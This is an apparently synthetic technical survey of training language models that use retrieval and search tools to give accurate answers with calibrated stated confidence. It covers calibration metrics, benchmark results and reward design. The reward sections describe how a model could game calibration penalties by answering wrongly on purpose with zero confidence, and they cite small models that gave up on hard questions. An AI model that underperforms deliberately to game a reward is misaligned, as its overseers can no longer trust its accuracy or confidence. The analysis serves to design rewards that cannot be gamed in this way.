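# Training language models for accuracy and calibrated confidence when they use retrieved evidence and tools

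## What it means for a model to be calibrated when it relies on outside evidence

A language model can give each of its answers a probability of being correct. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is correct, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Suppose someone asks a model with web search where Judge Day was born. The model finds a biography of Charles Bernard Day, a native of Alabama, and answers "Alabama" with 95% confidence, but the user meant another Judge Day, who came from Ohio. The answer is wrong even though the page was accurate and the model copied it correctly. Both judges are real and appear, with a third from Rhode Island, in *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024), a set of some 36,000 questions about people, places and things that share a name.

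The 95% confidence is the harmful part of that answer, because the user would probably have checked it if the model had given 40%. A developer who wants better confidence estimates can word the prompt more carefully, adjust the estimates afterwards with a formula fitted to past results, or train the model to produce them along with correct answers. Training usually costs the most, so it is worth doing only if it improves on the other two methods by enough to justify the expense.

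The number is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) obtain it by instructing the model to write a score from 0 to 100 between tags. Models also assign a probability to every token, or word fragment, that they generate. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a model can be well calibrated on its token probabilities and badly calibrated on its stated confidence, or the reverse. Users and most software that acts on the answer receive only the text, not the token probabilities.

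Outside evidence can reach a model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a separate program called a retriever picks documents and places them in the model's input. A model can also act as a search agent, which decides when to search, reads the results and may search again before answering. Xuan and colleagues class web search and retrieval as evidence tools, which return information that may be wrong or irrelevant, and code interpreters and calculators as verification tools, which return the result of an execution. An interpreter can still run the wrong program, but it won't return a document about the wrong person. In Xuan and colleagues' tests on a small model, search made overconfidence worse and code execution reduced it.

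Once the model has written "Alabama", the answer is either right or wrong, so nothing is left to chance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and treat confidence as the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information and computing power. Calibration is therefore a property of many answers, each with a confidence and a mark of right or wrong. It also depends on how the answers are marked. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in their RAG study *NOVA*, count a response as correct if it contains the reference answer as a string of text, so a reply that listed all three judges' home states would be marked correct.

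### Missing, wrong and misread evidence

An answer based on documents can be wrong because the documents lack the necessary evidence, because their evidence is misleading, or because the model misreads good evidence.

Missing evidence can cause most of a system's wrong answers. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) sorted 200 wrong answers from one RAG system and found that in 149 of them, the retriever had found no document with the supporting facts. The share will differ for other systems. When evidence is missing, a model can wrongly conclude that something didn't happen because the documents don't mention it. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a question about how much a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but had nothing on fundraising, and the model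 replied that the company had raised no funds.

A model can still justifiably have some confidence in an answer when evidence is missing. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated questions whose documents held enough information for a definite answer from questions whose documents did not. When the documents held too little information, the leading models of 2024 still answered 35–62% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers came from knowledge acquired in training, and some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. Stated confidence is the chance that the answer is right, which depends only partly on the quality of the documents.

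Wrong evidence is harder to detect because the documents look complete. Liu and colleagues call a passage counterfactual if it supports an incorrect answer, and the Alabama biography fits that definition even though every line of it may be true. It would probably also pass a check for sufficient context, since Joren and colleagues ask only whether the documents support some plausible answer and deliberately allow that answer to be false. Sometimes the documents cannot settle the question. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) asked five models whether historical records from the Mongol world referred to the same person. Every model scored zero out of five on pairs of different people with identical names when the name was the only evidence. Better handling of names could not have helped, so the models should have expressed doubt.

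A model can still misread the right text after retrieving it. In one error from the 2025 classification, a model incorrectly added two figures from the retrieved text and reported $50 million. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), which traces how information moves inside a model, associates such failures with shallow use of the documents, guided little by the question. Joren and colleagues also found that models gave wrong answers to a non-trivial share of questions even with sufficient documents, and concluded that better retrieval alone cannot solve the problem.

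The Judge Day case could belong under any of these headings. If the search never returned the Ohio judge's page, evidence was missing. If it returned both pages and the question named the court, the model misread the pages. If the question gave only the surname, more searching would find more judges without showing which one the user meant. A calibrated model has to give a sensible confidence estimate in all of these situations, usually without knowing which one it is in.

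### Measuring calibration with ten answers

The standard measures need only two inputs per answer: the stated confidence $q_i$, written as a fraction, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For example, a model might give five answers at 0.9 confidence and get three right, then give five more at 0.5 and get two right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after an evaluator has sorted the $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence:

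$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in a bin, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. Ten equal bins are usual. With the bin edges in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a confidence of 0.9 falls in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, and a confidence of 0.5 falls in the bin from 0.4 to 0.5. Each of these two bins holds half the answers. The higher bin has accuracy 0.6, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 0.3. The lower bin has accuracy 0.4, so its gap is 0.1. ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

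The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i-y_i)^2$$

Each right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the total squared error, each wrong answer at 0.9 adds 0.81, and each answer at 0.5 adds 0.25, whether right or wrong. The total is 0.03 + 1.62 + 1.25 = 2.90, so the Brier score over the ten answers is 0.29. The two wrong answers at 0.9 account for more than half of the total.

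The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the expected cost is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The model's stated confidence $q$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $q=p$. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.24 when it states 60% confidence and 0.33 when it states 90%.

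AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, bet that the right one has the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often the bet wins. With ties counted as half a win,

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(q^{+}>q^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(q^{+}=q^{-})$$

where $q^{+}$ is the confidence of a right answer and $q^{-}$ that of a wrong one. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the wrong answer is ahead in 4. AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60. Papers often print only the first term of the formula, which here would give 0.36. The difference is large because models tend to repeat a few round numbers, and ties are common.

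Keeping the same ten answers and changing only the confidence shows why none of these measures is enough alone.

| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five, 0.5 on five | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 on the first five, 0.4 on the rest | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 on all ten | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 on the right ones, 0.01 on the wrong ones | 0.48 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

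A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this case and therefore reports AUROC alongside ECE. The last row shows the opposite failure, in which confidences rank answers perfectly but are meaningless as probabilities. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) illustrates this with confidences as low as one in a billion.

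The second row shows the effect of correcting the confidence scores afterwards. Answers given 0.9 confidence were right 60% of the time and those given 0.5 were right 40% of the time, so the correction relabels 0.9 as 0.6 and 0.5 as 0.4. ECE drops to zero and the Brier score improves by 0.05, but AUROC doesn't change, because relabelling that preserves the order of the scores doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better. So when a trained model shows a lower ECE and the same AUROC, a simple correction might have achieved as much. A higher AUROC is stronger evidence that training has added something beyond such a correction.

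The Brier score combines calibration and ranking, but it also changes with accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% scores about 0.05, while the coin-flipper in the third row scores 0.25, although both are perfectly calibrated. ECE depends on the choice of bins. If four of the five answers at 0.5 had been right, ten bins would give an ECE of 0.30, but a single bin would give zero because overall confidence and accuracy would both be 0.7. Small samples also add noise. A model whose answers at 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time would still get three or fewer out of five right about 8% of the time.

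*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* computes accuracy over all responses but the confidence measures only over responses with a valid confidence number. If a model often leaves the number out, the two sets of figures cover different answers, which can distort a comparison.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the missing incentive for doubt

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make example responses more probable. To teach confidence this way, someone has to decide what confidence level each example should state. The right level depends on how often this particular model succeeds, which changes as the model learns.

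In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a rule or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. An accuracy-only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained its first model with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, without supervised fine-tuning beforehand. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

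The algorithm behind that result was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which most work on calibrated confidence also uses in some form. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each response then receives an advantage, its distance from the group's average in units of the group's spread:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

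Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, and limits how far a single update can move the model. Suppose two of eight sampled answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the question provides no training signal. For a search agent, each of the eight samples is a whole run of searching, reading and answering. Some versions, including the one in *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), do not divide by the spread.

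If those eight answers also state a confidence, a wrong answer at 95% and a wrong answer at 20% both get −0.58. A confidence stated after the answer cannot change the reward, so over many samples the training updates to it roughly cancel, and the reward does not make it more accurate. Training does change the reasoning that comes before the stated confidence, which may raise or lower that confidence.

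Answering "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, while picking one of the three judges at random earns a third of a point on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam that gives nothing for a blank. In their hypothetical example, a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise similar model that signals its uncertainty correctly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, make the same case against headline accuracy figures, which also put pressure on developers to favor models that guess.

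Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a reward for accuracy alone. Each question came with eight paragraphs, from which they had often removed some or all of the relevant ones. After training, they prompted the model for its confidence. Accuracy had risen from 39.7% to 63.0%, and ECE had fallen from 0.53 to 0.37 because more of the answers were right. But AUROC had fallen from 0.54 to 0.50, so the model's confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score was also 0.37. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same ECE, AUROC and Brier score at 63% accuracy. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

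## How overconfident models are with search and retrieval before calibration training

Rewarding a model only for accuracy does not correct overconfidence, but it may not cause it either. The model may have been overconfident from the start, and the tools it uses may reduce or increase that overconfidence. Xuan and colleagues tried to separate these effects in a pilot study on one small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

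### Search and code execution in the same model

They tested the model answering from memory, then with a tool that a prompt told it how to use, and then with the same tool after reinforcement learning with an accuracy-only reward. The tool was search for general-knowledge questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. Each set-up gets different questions wrong, so they compared confidence only on the set $W$ of questions that all three got wrong:

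$$\text{MCIP}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}q_i$$

MCIP stands for mean confidence on incorrect predictions. Each cell below gives accuracy on all the questions, followed by MCIP.

| Questions (tool) | From memory | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
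| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

With search, the model became more accurate but more certain of its wrong answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google, its average doubt about those answers fell from 12 points to 5. With code, its confidence in wrong answers fell on all three sets of mathematics problems. Both the increase in confidence with search and the decrease with code were statistically significant when trained tool use was compared with answering from memory.

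Search probably lowered ECE overall, because more answers were right, while making the remaining errors harder for a user to notice. The trained search agent had an ECE of 0.528 on Natural Questions. The same model answering from memory was right on 15.5% of questions, so if it was about 88% confident across all of them, its ECE was at least 0.72.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often fails visibly, with a syntax error or an exception, but a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. The passages also tend to share words with the query, which the model can mistake for support. They also suggest that the model treats having searched as due diligence. Their account is plausible, but the pilot study did not test it, for example by making some searches fail visibly.

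The results have other possible explanations. The tools were tested on different tasks, so part of the contrast may come from the mathematics problems themselves. Confidence on those problems started at 0.97, which left almost no room for it to rise. Prompted code use also cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.2% to 4.4%, so some of the drop in confidence may have come from the model's difficulty with an unfamiliar tool. Trained code use is better evidence for the paper's explanation, because accuracy rose while confidence in wrong answers fell further.

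Even then, the code agent was poorly calibrated. Its ECE was 0.69 on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, and 0.15 on the easier MATH-500. The search agent's ECE on Natural Questions was between the two, at 0.53, so the difficulty of the questions matters at least as much as the type of tool.

Larger models had the same problem to a lesser degree. A 7-billion-parameter search agent trained for accuracy alone had an ECE of 0.36 on Natural Questions and 0.42 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. Better retrieval can also reduce overconfidence without changing the model. On 1,000 short factual questions, the 3B agent had 34.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.61 when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. With live web search, its accuracy was 76.2%, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 24 points.

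### What misleading and useless passages do to confidence

When an agent chooses its own searches, it is hard to tell whether the model or the documents caused its overconfidence. Liu and colleagues controlled the documents instead, first giving four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters three Wikipedia passages per question from an ordinary retriever. Averaged over four sets of questions, ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 depending on the model and retriever, and AUROC from 0.55 to 0.68. ECE was lowest, at 0.17 to 0.27, on yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right about half the time. On Bamboogle, whose questions require combining several facts, ECE was 0.57 to 0.76.

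These figures can't show that retrieval caused the overconfidence, since the models might have been just as overconfident without it. So Liu and colleagues started again with one passage that supported the correct answer and added two that both contradicted that answer, both covered the right topic without answering the question, or were both irrelevant. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the added passages. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, averaged over Natural Questions and Bamboogle.

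| Added passages | ECE | AUROC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Up 31.6% and 35.1% | Down 9.1% and 16.1% | About the same |
| Related | Up | Down 4.6% and 10.7% | Up |
| Irrelevant | Up moderately | Down 8.6% and 15.7% | Up |

Liu and colleagues use the percent sign elsewhere for both percentage points and relative changes, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The directions are clear and suggest two separate faults. When a passage contradicted the correct one, the models chose one of the two and stated about the same confidence as before, despite now having good reason to doubt. When the extra passages contained nothing useful, the models became more confident.

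Irrelevant passages reduced AUROC almost as much as contradictory ones did. Filtering out only contradictory passages would therefore leave much of the AUROC loss in place.

Liu and colleagues think the sheer amount of information makes the models overconfident. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because whenever it added noise, it also increased the number of passages from one to three. A comparison with three passages that all supported the correct answer would have shown how much of the rise in confidence came from length alone. Passages written for the experiment may also differ from those a retriever returns.

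*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of prompting agents for confidence, and all three produced figures well above the agents' success rate. The paper attributes this to agents tending to justify actions they have already chosen, which would make them overconfident even with clean documents.

### Answering before the evidence is sufficient

Search agents can also go wrong by stopping their search too early. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, studied this in 28,493 runs on seven sets of questions, using agents that were all based on Qwen2.5-7B. After each search, GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, judged whether the results contained enough information to answer the question and whether they were clear, meaning they did not mix up several people or things. Evidence counted as good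 only if it passed both tests. The researchers had removed questions that agents could answer without searching, so memory was of limited help.

In 63.1% of runs, the untrained model gave a final answer without finding good evidence. Worked examples in the prompt reduced this share to 51.1%, and for agents trained by reinforcement learning it was 35.3%. However, training raised the share of runs in which an agent found good evidence but gave no answer, from 3.0% to 8.5%.

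In an appendix to the same study, Shao and colleagues report that trained agents answered before reaching sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs, which is much worse than 35.3%, and they do not reconcile the two figures. The four trained agents had individual rates between 22.6% and 46.1%, so 76.5% cannot be an average of the same measure. The 35.3% figure is safer to quote because it comes with a definition and a breakdown by agent.

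None of these figures involves stated confidence. Shao and colleagues use "calibration" for the decision about when to answer, and an agent that answered early with 10% confidence might be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense. Because an agent can learn to search for longer without learning to doubt what it finds, their results don't conflict with the pilot study, in which training raised confidence in wrong answers.

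Their trained agents were right 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence and 31.6% of the time with good evidence. A calibrated agent would therefore be nearly four times as confident when the evidence was good, but its confidence would still be only about 30% on these questions.

Search agents often answer wrongly even after retrieving the right evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that the agent had retrieved a document containing the answer in 36–52% of wrong runs, and had never retrieved one in the other 48–64%. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that, for four recent open models, evidence supporting the answer appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within three rounds of its retrieval 25–32% of the time. The agents mostly went on searching for support for their own guesses. For example, an agent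 that has guessed Alabama will search for judges from Alabama and find one, and the result looks like confirmation.

### Calibration of frontier search agents

Most of these experiments used small models. Figures for larger models come mainly from BrowseComp, a 2025 set of 1,266 difficult web-search questions, and from question sets modelled on it. BrowseComp's prompt asks for a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. The calibration errors below are binned gaps between confidence and accuracy, like ECE, written as percentages. The formulas vary between papers, so small differences between question sets mean little.

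*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese version of BrowseComp with 289 questions, reports that search increases calibration error and that BrowseComp's own results show the same trend. For example, DeepSeek-R1's calibration error rose from 59% to 65% with search, while its accuracy fell from 23.2% to 7.6%. The search product ran only one round of retrieval, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that poor results overrode the model's existing knowledge.

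Their other results make it hard to argue that search always harms calibration. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches repeatedly, had the highest accuracy at 42.9% and a calibration error of only 9%. In their table, the nine search products had an average calibration error of 49%, compared with 67% for the fifteen models without search. The two groups contain different models, so these averages don't show that search improves calibration.

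*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) allows a fairer comparison because every agent searched the same 100,195 documents for answers to the same 830 BrowseComp questions. With the better of two retrievers, three models had almost equal accuracy but very different calibration. GPT-4.1 was right 35.4% of the time with a calibration error of 54.7%, compared with 36.8% and 24.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 36.1% and 12.8% for Claude Opus 4. Since the questions and documents were the same, much of the gap in calibration must come from the models themselves.

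Changes that raise accuracy have less predictable effects on calibration. When Chen and colleagues replaced a keyword retriever with a stronger one, GPT-4.1's calibration error fell from 69.0% to 54.7%, but o3's rose from 12.6% to 16.8%, although its accuracy rose 14 points. Letting GPT-4.1 read whole documents added 8 points of accuracy but left its calibration error at 54%. More reasoning effort reduced calibration error in a 20-billion-parameter open model, but did not do so consistently in the 120-billion-parameter model from the same family.

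By mid-2026 the strongest agents answered over 90% of BrowseComp's questions correctly, and researchers had moved on to harder question sets. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions built from links between obscure Wikipedia pages. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions about Korea written by native speakers, and allows ten searches for each. Each table cell gives accuracy, then calibration error.

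| Agent | LoHoSearch | K-BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.7%, 48% | 45.7%, 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.0%, 35% | 30.0%, 18% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12.8%, 58% | 30.7%, 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6%, 31% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3%, 72% | Not tested |

If an agent is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error. By that estimate, GPT-5.5 was about 83% confident on LoHoSearch and 78% on K-BrowseComp, although it got fewer questions right on LoHoSearch. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about 50% confident on both. Each agent seems to have a usual level of confidence that barely changes with the difficulty of the questions.

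Some of the LoHoSearch calibration errors may be too high. Zhao and colleagues note that some models gave no confidence figure, and the BrowseComp grading prompt, which Zhou and colleagues reprint, records a missing figure as 100%.

Strong models are also overconfident on easier work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked agents from six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. With irrelevant files mixed in, GPT-5.6-sol gave at least 90% confidence on 118 of its 123 answers. Those answers averaged 98% confidence and were right 81% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Its answers in the same range averaged 94% confidence and were right 89% of the time, and only one of its six answers below 60% confidence was correct.

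Across all six agents, 72% of wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80%. That share fell to about 50% after Sánchez revised the grading. The original grader had rejected correct answers in unexpected formats, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", which made the agents look more overconfident than they were.

Inflated confidence scores can still be useful for ranking answers. Zhao and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose calibration error was 48%. A single answer was right 9.3% of the time, but the most confident of the 16 was right 24.6% of the time, which beat both voting methods they tried. At least one of the 16 answers was right for 38.3% of questions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* likewise describes agents' confidence as useful for ranking, but not as a probability unless a later step corrects it.

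### A diagnostic procedure

A developer can test a system for these faults before any calibration training, using a few hundred questions with known answers, preferably from the system's real use. If a group of 100 answers is 80% accurate, the standard error is 4 points, so smaller groups will show only large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

1. **Check the records.** Count missing answers and missing confidence figures separately instead of treating them as errors or as 100%. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), one agent ended 118 of 203 runs without an answer that the scoring program could read, in 23 cases because it had put the answer line in bold. Then read a sample of the answers marked wrong, and correct the grader if it is too strict.

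2. **Measure level and ranking.** Compute accuracy, average confidence, ECE and AUROC, as well as average confidence on wrong answers. High ECE with a good AUROC suggests that the confidence figures carry information on the wrong scale, which a correction afterwards may fix. An AUROC near 0.5 means there is little for such a correction to work with, and a low ECE is then no reassurance.

3. **Change the evidence.** Run the same questions without documents, with ordinary retrieval, and with the decisive passage placed directly in the input. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, direct delivery of the passage raised accuracy over unaided search by 26 points for one agent and 57 for another. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 reached 93.5% when it received all the supporting documents. A large gain of this kind means that the system mostly fails to find or pick out evidence, and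 better retrieval should come first. If accuracy stays low, the model is misreading what it has. Comparing confidence on the questions that the system got wrong in every run shows whether documents inflate it.

4. **Add noise.** Take questions that the system answers correctly with the decisive passage, and add two contradictory passages, then two irrelevant ones. To rule out an effect of length, also run a version with two more passages that support the correct answer. Confidence should fall when the passages conflict and stay the same when the extra ones are irrelevant.

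5. **Read the confident errors.** For each wrong answer above 80% confidence, record whether a document with the correct answer was missing, present but unused, or outweighed by a misleading one. For a search agent, record the number of searches as well. Wrong runs in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* were about twice as long as correct ones, so an agent that reports 95% after an unusually long search deserves a closer look.

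## Writing a reward for correctness and confidence together

An accuracy-only reward takes no account of stated confidence. Damani and colleagues repair this by subtracting the squared error that the Brier score uses. They call the method RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With $y=1$ for a right answer, $y=0$ for a wrong one and $q$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

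A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 20% confidence, a right answer earns 0.36 and a wrong one −0.04.

The danger in any such penalty is that failure is easy to predict. A model that replies with nonsense and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, so the penalty might teach it to fail on purpose. Whether that pays depends on how much the penalty counts relative to correctness, which a weight $k$ on the squared error makes explicit:

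$$R_k=y-k(q-y)^2$$

### Why honest confidence and the best answer pay most

Suppose an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right. The expected squared error is $p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$, as in the derivation of the Brier score's properness, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_k]=p-k\,p(1-p)-k(q-p)^2$$

As before, the stated confidence affects only the last term, so for any positive $k$ the model does best by stating its true chance of success. Its expected reward when it does so is

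$$V(p)=p-k\,p(1-p)$$

With $k=1$ this simplifies to $V(p)=p^2$, which rises with $p$. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability as its confidence. Damani and colleagues prove both results in a single theorem.

In the Judge Day example, suppose the evidence makes Ohio 60% likely, Alabama 30% and Rhode Island 10%. If the model states the matching probability as its confidence in whichever answer it gives, the average rewards for the three answers are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. With an accuracy-only reward, the averages would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which puts the answers in the same order.

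The squared value also gives a search agent a reason to check an answer it has already found. Suppose the agent is 60% sure the answer is Ohio, and another search would leave it either 90% or 30% sure, with equal probability. If it would answer "Ohio" in both cases, the search cannot raise accuracy, so an accuracy-only reward gives no reason to run it. Under RLCR, the expected reward rises from 0.36 to (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45, because the agent can state the right confidence in each case.

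### When failing on purpose pays better

The argument for honest confidence works for every positive $k$, but the argument for choosing the best answer does not. With $k=2$ and $p=0.3$, an honest attempt earns

$$0.3-2\times0.3\times0.7=-0.12$$

A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence receives a reward of 0, so the model should give up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. Such questions would make up much of a typical search agent's work, since Xuan and colleagues' small trained agent answered only 43% of Natural Questions correctly.

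Larger weights can even reverse the ranking of real answers. With $k=2$, Ohio earns 0.12, Alabama −0.12 and Rhode Island −0.08, so the model would earn more by naming the least likely judge than the second most likely. In general, giving up earns more than an honest attempt when $p$ is below $1-1/k$. This threshold is zero at $k=1$, so 1 is the largest safe weight.

Training on the squared error alone removes the reward for correctness altogether. The honest value is then $-p(1-p)$, which is 0 for an answer certain to be right, 0 for one certain to be wrong and −0.25 for one at even odds. Log loss, another proper scoring rule, has the same symmetry. It pays $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so its honest value is

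$$p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This is also zero at both ends and lowest in the middle, at −0.69. Under either rule, a model can get the maximum score on every question by giving a nonsense answer with 0% confidence, which is much easier than answering correctly.

Adding 1 for a correct answer removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose under squared error, but not under log loss. With log loss, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. The model therefore does better by discarding an answer that is more likely right than wrong. Damani and colleagues show that no finite bonus for correctness fixes this completely, because log loss has no upper limit. A larger bonus limits the problem to harder questions, but giving up still earns more when the chance of success is low enough. Squared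 error never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. Models do not always exploit these incentives, but *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports small models that gave up on hard questions under both kinds of unsafe reward.

### Why a safe reward may still push too weakly

At $p=0.1$ and $k=1$, an honest attempt earns 0.01 on average, slightly more than the 0 earned by giving up. The attempt earns 0.19 when it succeeds, which happens one time in ten, and −0.01 when it fails. If a group of eight samples contains seven such attempts and one refusal, there is a 48% chance that all seven attempts fail, and the refusal then gets the highest reward in the group.

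Reducing the weight to $k=1/3$ raises the average value of the attempt to 0.07, because a lucky success now earns 0.73. The reason is clearer if the reward is split in two:

$$y-\tfrac13(q-y)^2=\tfrac23\,y+\tfrac13\bigl[y-(q-y)^2\bigr]$$

This reward is one third of the RLCR reward plus a bonus of two thirds for being right, so the incentive to state honest confidence is only a third as strong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence instead of 60% lowers the expected reward by 0.03, compared with 0.09 under RLCR.

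There is some evidence that the weak push matters. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on questions whose supporting documents they had sometimes removed. When both relevant documents were missing, the untrained model declined to answer 27% of the time. Training with an accuracy-only reward cut this to 6%, while RLCR's reward left it at 25%. Accuracy on these questions was 21.3% with the accuracy-only reward and 18.9% with RLCR's. But the effect depends on the model. When they trained Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, with RLCR's reward, it declined to answer only 3% of the same questions and was more accurate than with the accuracy-only reward.

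### General conditions for a reward that models cannot game

Tan and colleagues extend the theory to any pair of functions $f(q)$, the reward for a right answer at confidence $q$, and $g(q)$, the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward is

$$E(q,p)=p\,f(q)+(1-p)\,g(q)$$

and its honest value is $V(p)=E(p,p)$. They call a reward non-hackable if it has three properties:

- **Interpretability:** $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls.
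- **Proper scoring:** for every $p$, $E(q,p)$ is highest at $q=p$.
- **Best effort:** $V(p)$ rises with $p$, so the model never gains by making itself less likely to be right.

Proper scoring in fact implies interpretability, so only two of the properties need checking. A weaker version of the definition allows ties, and a reward satisfies it exactly when some function $h$ exists such that

$$f'(q)=(q-1)\,h(q),\qquad g'(q)=q\,h(q),\qquad h(q)\le 0,\qquad f(0)\ge g(0)$$

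where $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the limits as confidence approaches zero. If $h$ is negative everywhere, the strict version holds.

The first two equations fix the exchange rate between gains and losses. At 80% confidence, where the odds of success are 4 to 1, a small increase in confidence must cost four times as much after a wrong answer as it gains after a right one. The two effects then cancel for a model whose true chance is 80%, leaving it no reason to move. More formally, the slope of the expected reward is

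$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial q}=(q-p)\,h(q)$$

which is positive below $p$ and negative above it.

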